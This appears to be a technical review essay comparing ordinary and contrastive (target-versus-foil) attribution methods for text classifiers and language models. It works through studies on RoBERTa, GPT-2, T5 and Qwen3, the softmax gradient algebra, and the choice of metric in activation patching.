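They fine-tuned three sizes each of the language models RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. Two datasets, SST2 (film reviews) and DynaSent (sentences written to be difficult), contained short texts with positive or negative sentiment. The other two had more labels. One contained 10,000 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians, and the other contained 10,000 Wikipedia abstracts about animal species from eight groups, such as birds and insects.

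RoBERTa and GPT-2 received a new last layer with one output per label. T5 writes its answer as text, so its logit for the token "nurse" competes with the logits of every other token in the vocabulary, not just those for the four other occupations.

Eberle and colleagues did not compute attributions of softmax probabilities. This hardly matters for two labels, because input times gradient ranks the words identically for the probability and for the logit difference z_t − z_f. With five or eight labels the rankings can differ, so we cannot conclude from the study that explaining probabilities adds nothing to explaining logits.

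### Agreement with two, five and eight labels

For the sentiment datasets, Eberle and colleagues used LRP on the middle-sized RoBERTa. In each text they kept as many top-scoring words as people had marked, then compared the resulting sets of words using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the film reviews, kappa was 0.99 between the ordinary and contrastive attributions, but 0.46 between the attributions and the words people marked.

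For the datasets with more labels, they reported the rank correlation between the two attributions:

| Texts | Model | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 5 labels | RoBERTa | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Biographies, 5 labels | GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Biographies, 5 labels | T5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Animals, 8 labels | RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Animals, 8 labels | GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
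| Animals, 8 labels | T5 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Differences in accuracy do not explain these results. The small T5 classified biographies almost as well as the large RoBERTa (0.886 and 0.892), but its correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.93 for RoBERTa.

### Why the two attributions agree

Part of the agreement is arithmetic, because the target's logit appears in both explained quantities. Let r be the correlation, across the words of a text, between the target's attributions and the foil's. If both sets of attributions have the same spread, the correlation between the target's attributions and the pairwise contrast is

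√((1 − r) / 2)

| Relation between the target's and the foil's attributions | r | Correlation of the logit with the pairwise contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Exact opposites | −1 | 1 |
| One of five classes that sum to zero, otherwise unrelated | −0.25 | 0.79 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.71 |
| Largely shared | 0.7 | 0.39 |

The two kinds of explanation can therefore have a correlation of about 0.7 without any special resemblance. GPT-2's results for biographies are close to what five otherwise unrelated classes would produce. RoBERTa's results correspond to values of r between −0.55 and −0.73, and T5's to values between 0.23 and 0.71. These are rough estimates, since the formula is for ordinary correlation but Eberle and colleagues reported rank correlation.

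Training can make r negative because cross-entropy pushes the classes' weights in opposite directions. With two labels and a small mean weight vector, each logit's attribution is about half the attribution of the difference between the logits, so the two rankings are nearly the same. Eberle and colleagues suggest that LRP already computes evidence for one class in contrast to the other. This describes the result correctly, but the contrast comes from training, since LRP starts from only one logit.

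This may also explain T5's low correlations. To write "nurse", T5 must give it a higher logit than thousands of tokens that are not occupations. Any input feature that makes T5 more likely to write an occupation can raise the logits for "nurse" and "surgeon" together, so its effect appears in the logit attribution but cancels in the contrast. The gap between RoBERTa and GPT-2 must have another explanation, because both had a new last layer with one output per label.

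Distinctive keywords increase the agreement too. Suppose that "dental" adds 4 to the dentist logit and −1 to each of the other four. Its pairwise contrast is then 5 against any foil. If every word in the biography followed this pattern, the contrasts would be 1.25 times the logit attributions, and both would rank the words in the same order. A word like "patients" might instead add 1.5 to both physician and nurse and −1 to the other three. Its contrast for physician is then 0 against nurse but 2.5 against dentist.

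The similarity of the labels matters more than their number. RoBERTa's two attributions agreed more on eight groups of animals than on five medical occupations. The animals were also easier to classify, with accuracies of about 0.98, which suggests their abstracts contained clearer clues.

The two attributions were also more alike when the model was more certain. For RoBERTa with LRP, the correlation between certainty and similarity was 0.6 to 0.73. When the model is less certain, many words often support both leading occupations, and a contrast removes these words. Eriksson and colleagues saw the same pattern in bird photographs.

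### Rank correlation and the top few words

A rank correlation counts every word, but readers usually look only at the few with the highest scores. Suppose a biography has 60 words, and the five highest-ranked words swap places with the next five. The top-five lists before and after the swap have no words in common, but the rank correlation is 0.993 because the other 50 words keep their places.

Eberle and colleagues give an example from the large RoBERTa, whose correlation on biographies was 0.93. When they explained the logit for "nurse", the highest-scoring word was "worked". When they explained nurse rather than another occupation, the highest-scoring word was "abortion", and the scores were concentrated on fewer words. (The other occupation is surgeon in their text but psychologist in the caption.) They picked this example by hand, so it does not show how often the top word changes.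 The correlations do not show this either.

### The words people marked

For 100 of the biographies, Eberle and colleagues recruited people online to mark the words that justified the label, with three people per biography in each setting. The ordinary question was "Why is the person in the following short bio described as a nurse?" The contrastive version added "rather than a physician" or named another of the five occupations instead.

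People marked about eight words in the ordinary setting, where the question had no foil, and about four in the contrastive setting. In the biography of a surgeon trained in facial plastic surgery and in head and neck surgery, they marked "Otolaryngology" and "medical degree" only in the ordinary setting; a medical degree does not distinguish a surgeon from a physician.

The choices were otherwise similar. Kappa between the two settings ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the occupation, about the same as between people who had answered the same question. Even if all four contrastive words in a 100-word biography were among the eight ordinary ones, kappa would be only about 0.65. The results therefore fit with people choosing from the same words when given a foil, but choosing fewer. Agreement was highest for dentists and lowest for physicians, whose biographies often lack an obvious keyword.

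Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively by default, but the study's design allows another interpretation. The guidelines for both settings listed the five occupations, so people who answered the ordinary question also knew the alternatives and may have compared the label with the other four without being asked to. In the contrastive setting, the researchers told participants to leave out words that fitted the foil, and selected them partly by checking that they followed this rule. Some of the fall from eight words to four must come from these instructions. The experiment shows that naming a foil narrows an explanation, but it does not show whether people have a foil in mind when nobody names one.

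The researchers caution against treating the marked words as a record of reasoning. Participants received the label before looking for evidence, so their marks show how people justify a given decision rather than how they would reach it. Eye movements might better reflect how people reach a decision. On the film reviews, kappa between the words people looked at and the words marked was only 0.31, although different people supplied the two kinds of data.

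Both kinds of attribution matched the human marks about equally well. For LRP on the middle-sized models, kappa over all five occupations differed between the two by at most 0.06 in most comparisons. However, agreement with human marks measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. People never marked gendered words, but the models' five highest-scoring words sometimes included them, especially for nurse and surgeon, the occupations with the most unequal gender balance in the data. An attribution that correctly shows that a model relies on "she" would therefore match the human marks less well.

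### Later tests on text classifiers

Later work supports the explanation based on keywords. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared the words people marked with the words four large language models gave as reasons for their own answers. On English film reviews, agreement (kappa) was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, it was 0.21 to 0.48 for "excessive overtime", which articles often signal with words such as "hours" and "day". It was 0.12 to 0.17 for "abuse of vulnerability", which has few clear signs.

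Brandl and Eberle also computed LRP and input times gradient, and both often gave the highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens every text. If such a marker raises the logits of both possible answers equally, a pairwise contrast would remove its contribution. They did not repeat the comparison of ordinary and contrastive attributions, so their results do not show whether this happens.

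Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested faithfulness instead, using only contrastive attributions with the runner-up class as the foil. They masked the highest-scoring words in a text, and a second language model filled the gaps with words meant to change the classifier's answer to the foil. The better the attribution, the fewer words should need replacing. On film reviews, the best method required masking 33.4 per cent of the text on average, compared with 44.6 per cent when words were masked in random order. On news articles classified into four topics, the figures were 42.0 and 44.0 per cent.

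A contrastive attribution can therefore be barely better than chance at finding the words that decide between two labels. News articles may contain so many words about their topic that no small set of them decides the label. The researchers also stopped masking at 50 per cent, which narrowed the differences between methods.

Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than a random order on either kind of text, but this may not be a fair test of contrasts. For both methods, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh scaled the target's and the foil's attributions to the same overall length before subtracting them, so the result no longer explains z_t − z_f. In the earlier biography where "clinic" added 3 to both the nurse and surgeon logits, this scaling would give the word an attribution of −0.03 instead of 0. In other biographies the error could be much larger.

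*Contrast-CAT* (2025) uses "contrast" in a different sense, introducing a method that compares a text's activations with those of texts from other classes. This changes the reference input, like the choice of baseline in Integrated Gradients, whereas Eberle and colleagues changed the quantity being explained. The method's strong results in faithfulness tests therefore do not show whether it is better to explain one logit or the difference between two.

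None of these studies compares explanations of probabilities with explanations of logits on a large set of similar labels. Eberle and colleagues suggest that datasets with hundreds of closely related labels could give different results from theirs. Jacovi and colleagues' results on 27 occupations give some idea of how much the choice of foil can matter. When their model predicted "paralegal", names and pronouns favoured paralegal over attorney by 10.5 percentage points, over accountant by 1.2 and over composer by 0.02.

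But an ordinary explanation, without a foil, can sometimes match a contrastive one. Jacovi and colleagues also examined errors by a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In most of their printed examples, the most important word or phrase was the same with no foil as with the correct label as the foil. They suggest that the ordinary explanation may contain an implicit contrast. With three labels, the correct one is often the only strong alternative to a wrong prediction.

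### Readers and their expected answers

Readers may not want a contrastive explanation, even a faithful one. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, showed people outputs from a text classifier and asked what explanation they would like. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features had led to it. When the output did not match, they tended to prefer an explanation of how the system worked. Their preferences also depended on whether they chose from a list or answered in their own words. These findings complicate the view that people who see a surprising output mainly want to know why the classifier produced it rather than another.

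People may still learn more from a contrast than they ask for. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, with 628 participants who chose exercises for fictional people with different goals and abilities. The explanations used a similar subtraction, although the task was not text classification. A linear model scored each exercise, and the researchers subtracted the foil's contributions from those of the recommended exercise. GPT-4 then turned the differences into prose.

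Their foil was the exercise that a second model, trained on laypeople's choices, expected people to pick. Participants later answered new questions without help:

| Help during the earlier questions | Correct answers afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Recommendation with a one-sided explanation | 39 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43 |
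| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47 |

People learned significantly more with the predicted foil than with the one-sided explanation. Its advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant, although even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice. Contrasts did not make people more accurate while they had help, nor did they reduce reliance on wrong recommendations, which people followed 58 per cent of the time with either the predicted foil or the one-sided explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that in these cases the foil was an even worse choice, so the contrast made the wrong recommendation look good.

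The class a text classifier ranks second is the easiest foil to choose automatically, but it may not be the label the reader expected. If the model ranks nurse first and surgeon second, a reader who expected physician would learn more from the difference between the nurse and physician logits.

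## Language models and next-token prediction

A language model such as GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Each prediction is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, one for every token in the vocabulary. Choosing a token settles part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once, so an attribution for one token mixes the evidence for all of these. T5's lower correlations on the biographies are consistent with this, since T5 also chose among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

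### "Barking" rather than "crying"

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word rules out most tokens that are not "-ing" verbs, but "crying" and "walking" fit equally well after it. The word that favours "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

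Suppose that "from" adds 4 to the logit of every "-ing" verb and nothing to other tokens. Its contribution then cancels in both contrasts, and it nearly cancels when we explain the probability of "barking". If other "-ing" verbs hold 95 per cent of the rivals' probability, the weighted contrast for "from" is 4 − 0.95 × 4 = 0.2. But the probability map would list "dog" and "stop" together, without showing which alternative each word excludes.

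Yin and Neubig adapted gradient norm, gradient times input, and erasure to explain q_t − q_f, where q is the model's output for a token. Erasure replaces the vector that represents a word with zeros and records the change in q_t − q_f, so it needs a separate run of the model for every word. They are not consistent about what q is. They give the logit as an example when they define the methods, but later refer to the difference between the model's probabilities, which other tokens also affect.

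### Tests with grammatical evidence

Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the evidence for "themselves" rather than "herself". They ranked the words of each sentence by attribution, then scored each method by averaging one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence word. A score of 1 means an evidence word always ranked first.

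| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.58 | – | 0.59 | – |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The foil helped in all six comparisons, but most of the gains are small, and so is the lead over a random order.

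The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of sentence. For "Katherine can't help herself", where the evidence is the name at the start, naming "himself" as the foil raised the score of gradient times input on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. For "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the evidence is "this", naming "mice" as the foil lowered it from 0.98 to 0.51. Ordinary attribution tends to highlight the word just before the prediction, which is the evidence in the second case, so its high score there may be due more to position than to grammar. On GPT-2, the advantage of contrastive attributions grew with the distance between the evidence and the prediction.

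The test also assumes that the model uses the evidence a grammarian would use. When GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability, contrastive attributions had no clear advantage. This is not necessarily a flaw in the attributions, because the evidence word may have had little influence on a wrong choice.

Yin and Neubig then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted.

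| Explanation | Correct guesses (%) | Explanations rated useful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | – |
| Gradient times input, no foil | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6 | 63.9 |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6 | 64.9 |

After allowing for differences between students and word pairs, the foil raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, which was barely significant (p = 0.050), though students found the contrastive explanations useful more often. Students did worst on the pairs "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green", which Yin and Neubig describe as often interchangeable.

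### Logit differences traced through the layers

In a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A token's logit is the final state of this stream multiplied by the token's output vector, so it is a sum of contributions from the layers. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues used this to build ALTI-Logit in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023).

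ALTI-Logit first divides each attention block's contribution to a logit among the positions the block read from. Attention blocks move information between words, so by the middle layers a word's position also contains information from other words. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates how much of each position's information came from each original word and divides the position's contribution in those proportions. If two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and a word supplied half of the first and a quarter of the second, the word's score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Subtracting the foil's scores from the target's gives the contrastive version.

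In one example, GPT-2 Small was given "A report about the Impressionists" and assigned a probability of 2.2 per cent to "has" and 0.1 per cent to "have". ALTI-Logit attributed the difference of 3.1 between their logits mainly to "report", the singular noun that governs the verb. Other tokens had almost 98 per cent of the probability, so an attribution map for the probability of "has" would mostly have compared it with words unrelated to subject-verb agreement.

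Ferrando and colleagues scored contrastive attributions on GPT-2 Small in the same way as Yin and Neubig:

| Evidence | ALTI-Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant subject of a verb | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Name of the person receiving something | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Verb that requires a living agent | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
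| "Even", which rules out "ever" | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

All the methods explain the same kind of contrast, so these gaps come from the methods alone. They are much larger than the gains Yin and Neubig got from adding a foil. ALTI-Logit did best where the evidence was far away, but did worse than a random order on "even".

ALTI-Logit's word scores leave out what the feed-forward blocks between the attention blocks add, so they do not account for the whole logit difference. Ferrando and colleagues analysed those blocks separately and found units that help with grammar. One consistently raised the logits of singular nouns relative to those of plural nouns after "this" or "that".

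### Inseq's default

Many researchers compute attributions for language models with Inseq, a software library for models that generate text. The library explains the probability of the next token by default, according to *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a tutorial in its documentation. The tutorial's justification is that most studies explain logits and that the softmax "doesn't affect the attribution scores". The latest version's documentation still contained this claim in September 2025.

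The claim is false in general. By the gradient identity, the probability's gradient is proportional to the target's logit gradient minus the weighted average of the rivals' gradients. The two maps agree up to scale only if that average is itself a multiple c of the target's gradient:

∇p_t = p_t (1 − p_t) (1 − c) ∇z_t

Two tokens whose logits always move in opposite directions meet this condition, with c = −1. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens will rarely meet it. In the example above, "from" contributes 4 to the logit of "barking" but only 0.2 to the weighted contrast. The softmax keeps the tokens in the same order, so the most probable token also has the highest logit, but that order does not determine how an output changes with the input, which is what an attribution measures.

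Someone who follows the tutorial and compares an Inseq map with a published logit map may therefore attribute a difference between the maps to the models, when it comes from the quantity each map explains.

Inseq also has a contrastive option, which explains p_t − p_f. The tutorial uses it to examine why a model translating "I said hi to the manager" into Italian chose the masculine article "il" rather than the feminine "la". It gives the difference as 70 per cent, presumably percentage points, and the attribution points to the word "manager". This is a plausible case of gender bias, but other tokens in the vocabulary can still influence the result. Explaining log p_t − log p_f instead would remove their influence, because this quantity equals the difference between the two logits at this position.

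### From one token to a sentence

That equality holds only while the two sentences share everything before the token in question. After "il" and "la", the model predicts "manager" from two different contexts, u and v. If Z is the sum of the exponentials in the softmax denominator, then

log p(manager | u) − log p(manager | v) = z(u) − z(v) − [log Z(u) − log Z(v)]

The two softmax denominators no longer cancel, so the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary affect the explanation again. Inseq's contrastive option makes this kind of comparison at every position after the two sequences first differ.

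Explaining a whole answer raises a further problem, because the model predicts each token from both the prompt and the tokens it has already written. The log-probability of the text is the sum of these tokens' log-probabilities. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attributing a prediction to everything before it from attributing it to the prompt alone, and calls confusing the two the "self-attribution fallacy". If "il" receives a high score for the prediction of "manager", the model used an article it had just written, but the score does not show which English word led it to write that article. Naming a foil does not prevent this confusion, which can arise with a logit, a probability or a difference.

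### Near-synonyms as rivals

Large vocabularies contain many tokens that would fit a given context equally well. In the softmax, "large" competes with "big" just as "small" does. An explanation of the probability of "big" therefore subtracts evidence that the subject is big, because that evidence also supports "large".

Suppose a linear model continues "Wow, that baby elephant is" and only three tokens are possible. Invented contributions give logits of 4 for "big", 3 for "large" and 2 for "small", which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

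| Word | "big" logit | "large" logit | "small" logit | Gradient of p("big") | Gradient of p("big") + p("large") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wow" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.060 |
| "baby" | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.120 | −0.164 |
| "elephant" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.246 |

In the map for "big", "Wow" comes first, because an informal exclamation favours "big" over "large". "Elephant" comes second, although it is the only word that suggests size. The map is correct, but much of it explains word choice.

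Adding the probabilities of the two synonyms before computing the gradient solves this. For a set of tokens C with total probability P, the gradient is

∇P = P (1 − P) [Σ_{c∈C} (p_c / P) ∇z_c − Σ_{s∉C} (p_s / (1 − P)) ∇z_s]

The first sum averages over the tokens in the set, and the second over those outside it. "Big" and "large" now support the same outcome instead of competing, and "elephant" moves to first place. If P is close to 1, the factor P (1 − P) shrinks all the scores. The log-odds of the set avoid this and give "elephant" 3, "baby" −2 and "Wow" 0.73. Xie and colleagues used the same construction for groups of image classes.

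The pairwise contrast has a similar problem. Software that picks the runner-up as the foil would choose "large" here, and the explanation would consist entirely of "Wow". The foil should be "small", or a set of words for small things, if the goal is to explain the judgement about size.

Someone has to choose the set, however, and which words are synonyms depends on the context. For example, "large" can often replace "big", but not in "big sister". The set should also include spelling variants. Yin and Neubig grouped foils that had similar explanations. For the target "black", one group contained "Black" and "BLACK" along with other colours, and another contained nationalities and regions, such as "Asian" and "Italian". Such groups could suggest sets, but the first group shows that tokens with similar explanations are not always synonyms.

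### Metrics for activation patching

The same choice arises when researchers look for the parts of a model that produce an answer. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". They then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If the answer moves back towards "Paris", the component matters. The metric for this movement has the same role as the explained quantity in an attribution.

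*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares three metrics: the probability of the correct answer, the logit difference between the correct and the corrupted answer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run's distribution. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

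The table shows how three invented components would change four possible metrics. In the first two rows, "Mary" starts at a probability of 0.5, "John" at 0.1 and "the" at 0.1, and other non-name words share the remaining 0.3.

| Effect of the component | "Mary" logit | Probability of "Mary" | Log-probability of "Mary" | "Mary" minus "John" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to every name | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0 |
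| Adds 3 to "the" | 0 | −0.33 | −1.07 | 0 |
| Subtracts 2 from "Mary", which starts at 0.03 | −2 | −0.026 | −1.97 | −2 |

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because of cases like the first row. A component that favours all names is useful, but it does not help to choose between Mary and John, so it does not affect the logit difference. The drawback is that the logit difference does not change in the second row either, even though that component would make "the" the most probable continuation and the model would no longer name anyone.

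The third row shows why Zhang and Nanda advise against probability. Earlier research had identified two attention heads, components of the attention blocks, that lower the logit of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input by swapping names, the correct name's probability averaged 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant −0.027 or below. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it. The invented component would also go undetected, although it divides the odds of "Mary" by more than seven. Using either the logit difference or the divergence, they detected both heads. When they replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

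This is also saturation, but at a probability near 0. By the algebra, the log-probability would not have this problem because it has no lower limit, but Zhang and Nanda did not test it. However, the log-probability can miss components that strengthen an answer whose probability is already near 1, and it does not cancel a general preference for names. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it would detect the case in the second row, but a single number does not show which tokens' probabilities changed.

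The choice of metric can also change where a model seems to store knowledge. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of five feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL as it completed factual statements. When they swapped the subject of a statement for another, the total effect of patching at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference.

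### Errors in current models

The studies above used short sentences and models from 2022 or earlier. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the pairwise contrast to mistakes that newer models made on standard benchmarks. It used a version of LRP designed for transformers to explain z_t − z_f, where t is the first wrong token and f is a better alternative. Most of the models came from the open Qwen3 family, with up to 8 billion parameters.

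The hardest step was finding a foil. Four language models proposed candidates for the first wrong token, and people checked them. Replacing the wrong token with the foil then had to result in the model giving a correct answer, and the foil's logit had to be lower than the wrong token's by more than 1.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Usable pair of tokens (%) | No suitable foil (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
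| IFEval, following instructions | 265 | 20.8 | 67.3 |
| GAIA2, multi-step agent tasks | 300 | 17.0 | 68 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7 | 37.7 |
| EvalPlus, programming | 270 | 19.6 | 36.8 |

The rule usefully excludes near-synonyms of the error, which would not repair the answer, but it also restricts the findings to mistakes that changing a single token can fix. No single token can fix a plan that goes wrong gradually, and Tan and colleagues suggest that future work contrast phrases or reasoning steps.

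Among the usable cases, the input attributions alone revealed a recognisable fault in most failures on every benchmark except MATH. The most common fault was too little weight on a relevant word. One prompt banned commas, but the smallest Qwen3 model wrote a comma where " and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model, but it did in a larger one. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. For example, one model continued (1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4 with "0" instead of "1", and the attributions show which input tokens favoured "0" but not how the calculation failed.

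Two checks support the attributions. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to make the model drop the wrong token. In 12 cases, Tan and colleagues also tried three other foils, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. They conclude that their findings depend little on the exact foil. However, a quarter of the list still changed, and the stability is partly arithmetic, because every contrast includes the wrong token's logit.

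Brandl and Eberle found that ordinary attributions often give the highest scores to formatting markers, such as the one that opens a text. Tan and colleagues report that such markers often receive disproportionately high scores even when the attribution explains the difference between two logits, and they exclude the markers before rescaling their maps. At least under this form of LRP, then, the markers do not affect both tokens' logits equally.

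Tan and colleagues built attribution graphs for cases that the input could not explain. These graphs trace the logit difference back through the hidden states of each layer. In one case, the model should have begun its answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First", whose logit was 5.25 higher. Support for the brackets rose sharply at layer 16 and briefly overtook support for "First", which regained the lead in later layers. Related research, including Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs, uses sparse, more readable features as nodes, which requires much more computation.

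With either kind of node, the output being explained determines which shared effects cancel. A graph of one logit includes effects that raise every token's logit together. Subtracting the vocabulary's mean logit removes these but keeps effects that favour a group of tokens, such as "-ing" verbs or names. A graph of the difference between two logits also removes effects that the two tokens share, including those of components that narrowed the choice to them.

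Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the smallest model's IFEval errors. Most of the larger models' logit differences moved towards the correct token, and the attributions of the instructions, the rest of the prompt and the answer so far all became more negative. They take this as evidence that larger models attend more to the task. But the attributions roughly add up to the logit difference, so their total has to fall when that difference moves towards the correct token, whatever the reason. A growing share of the total for the instructions would be stronger evidence, because a general shift towards the correct token could also lower all three parts.
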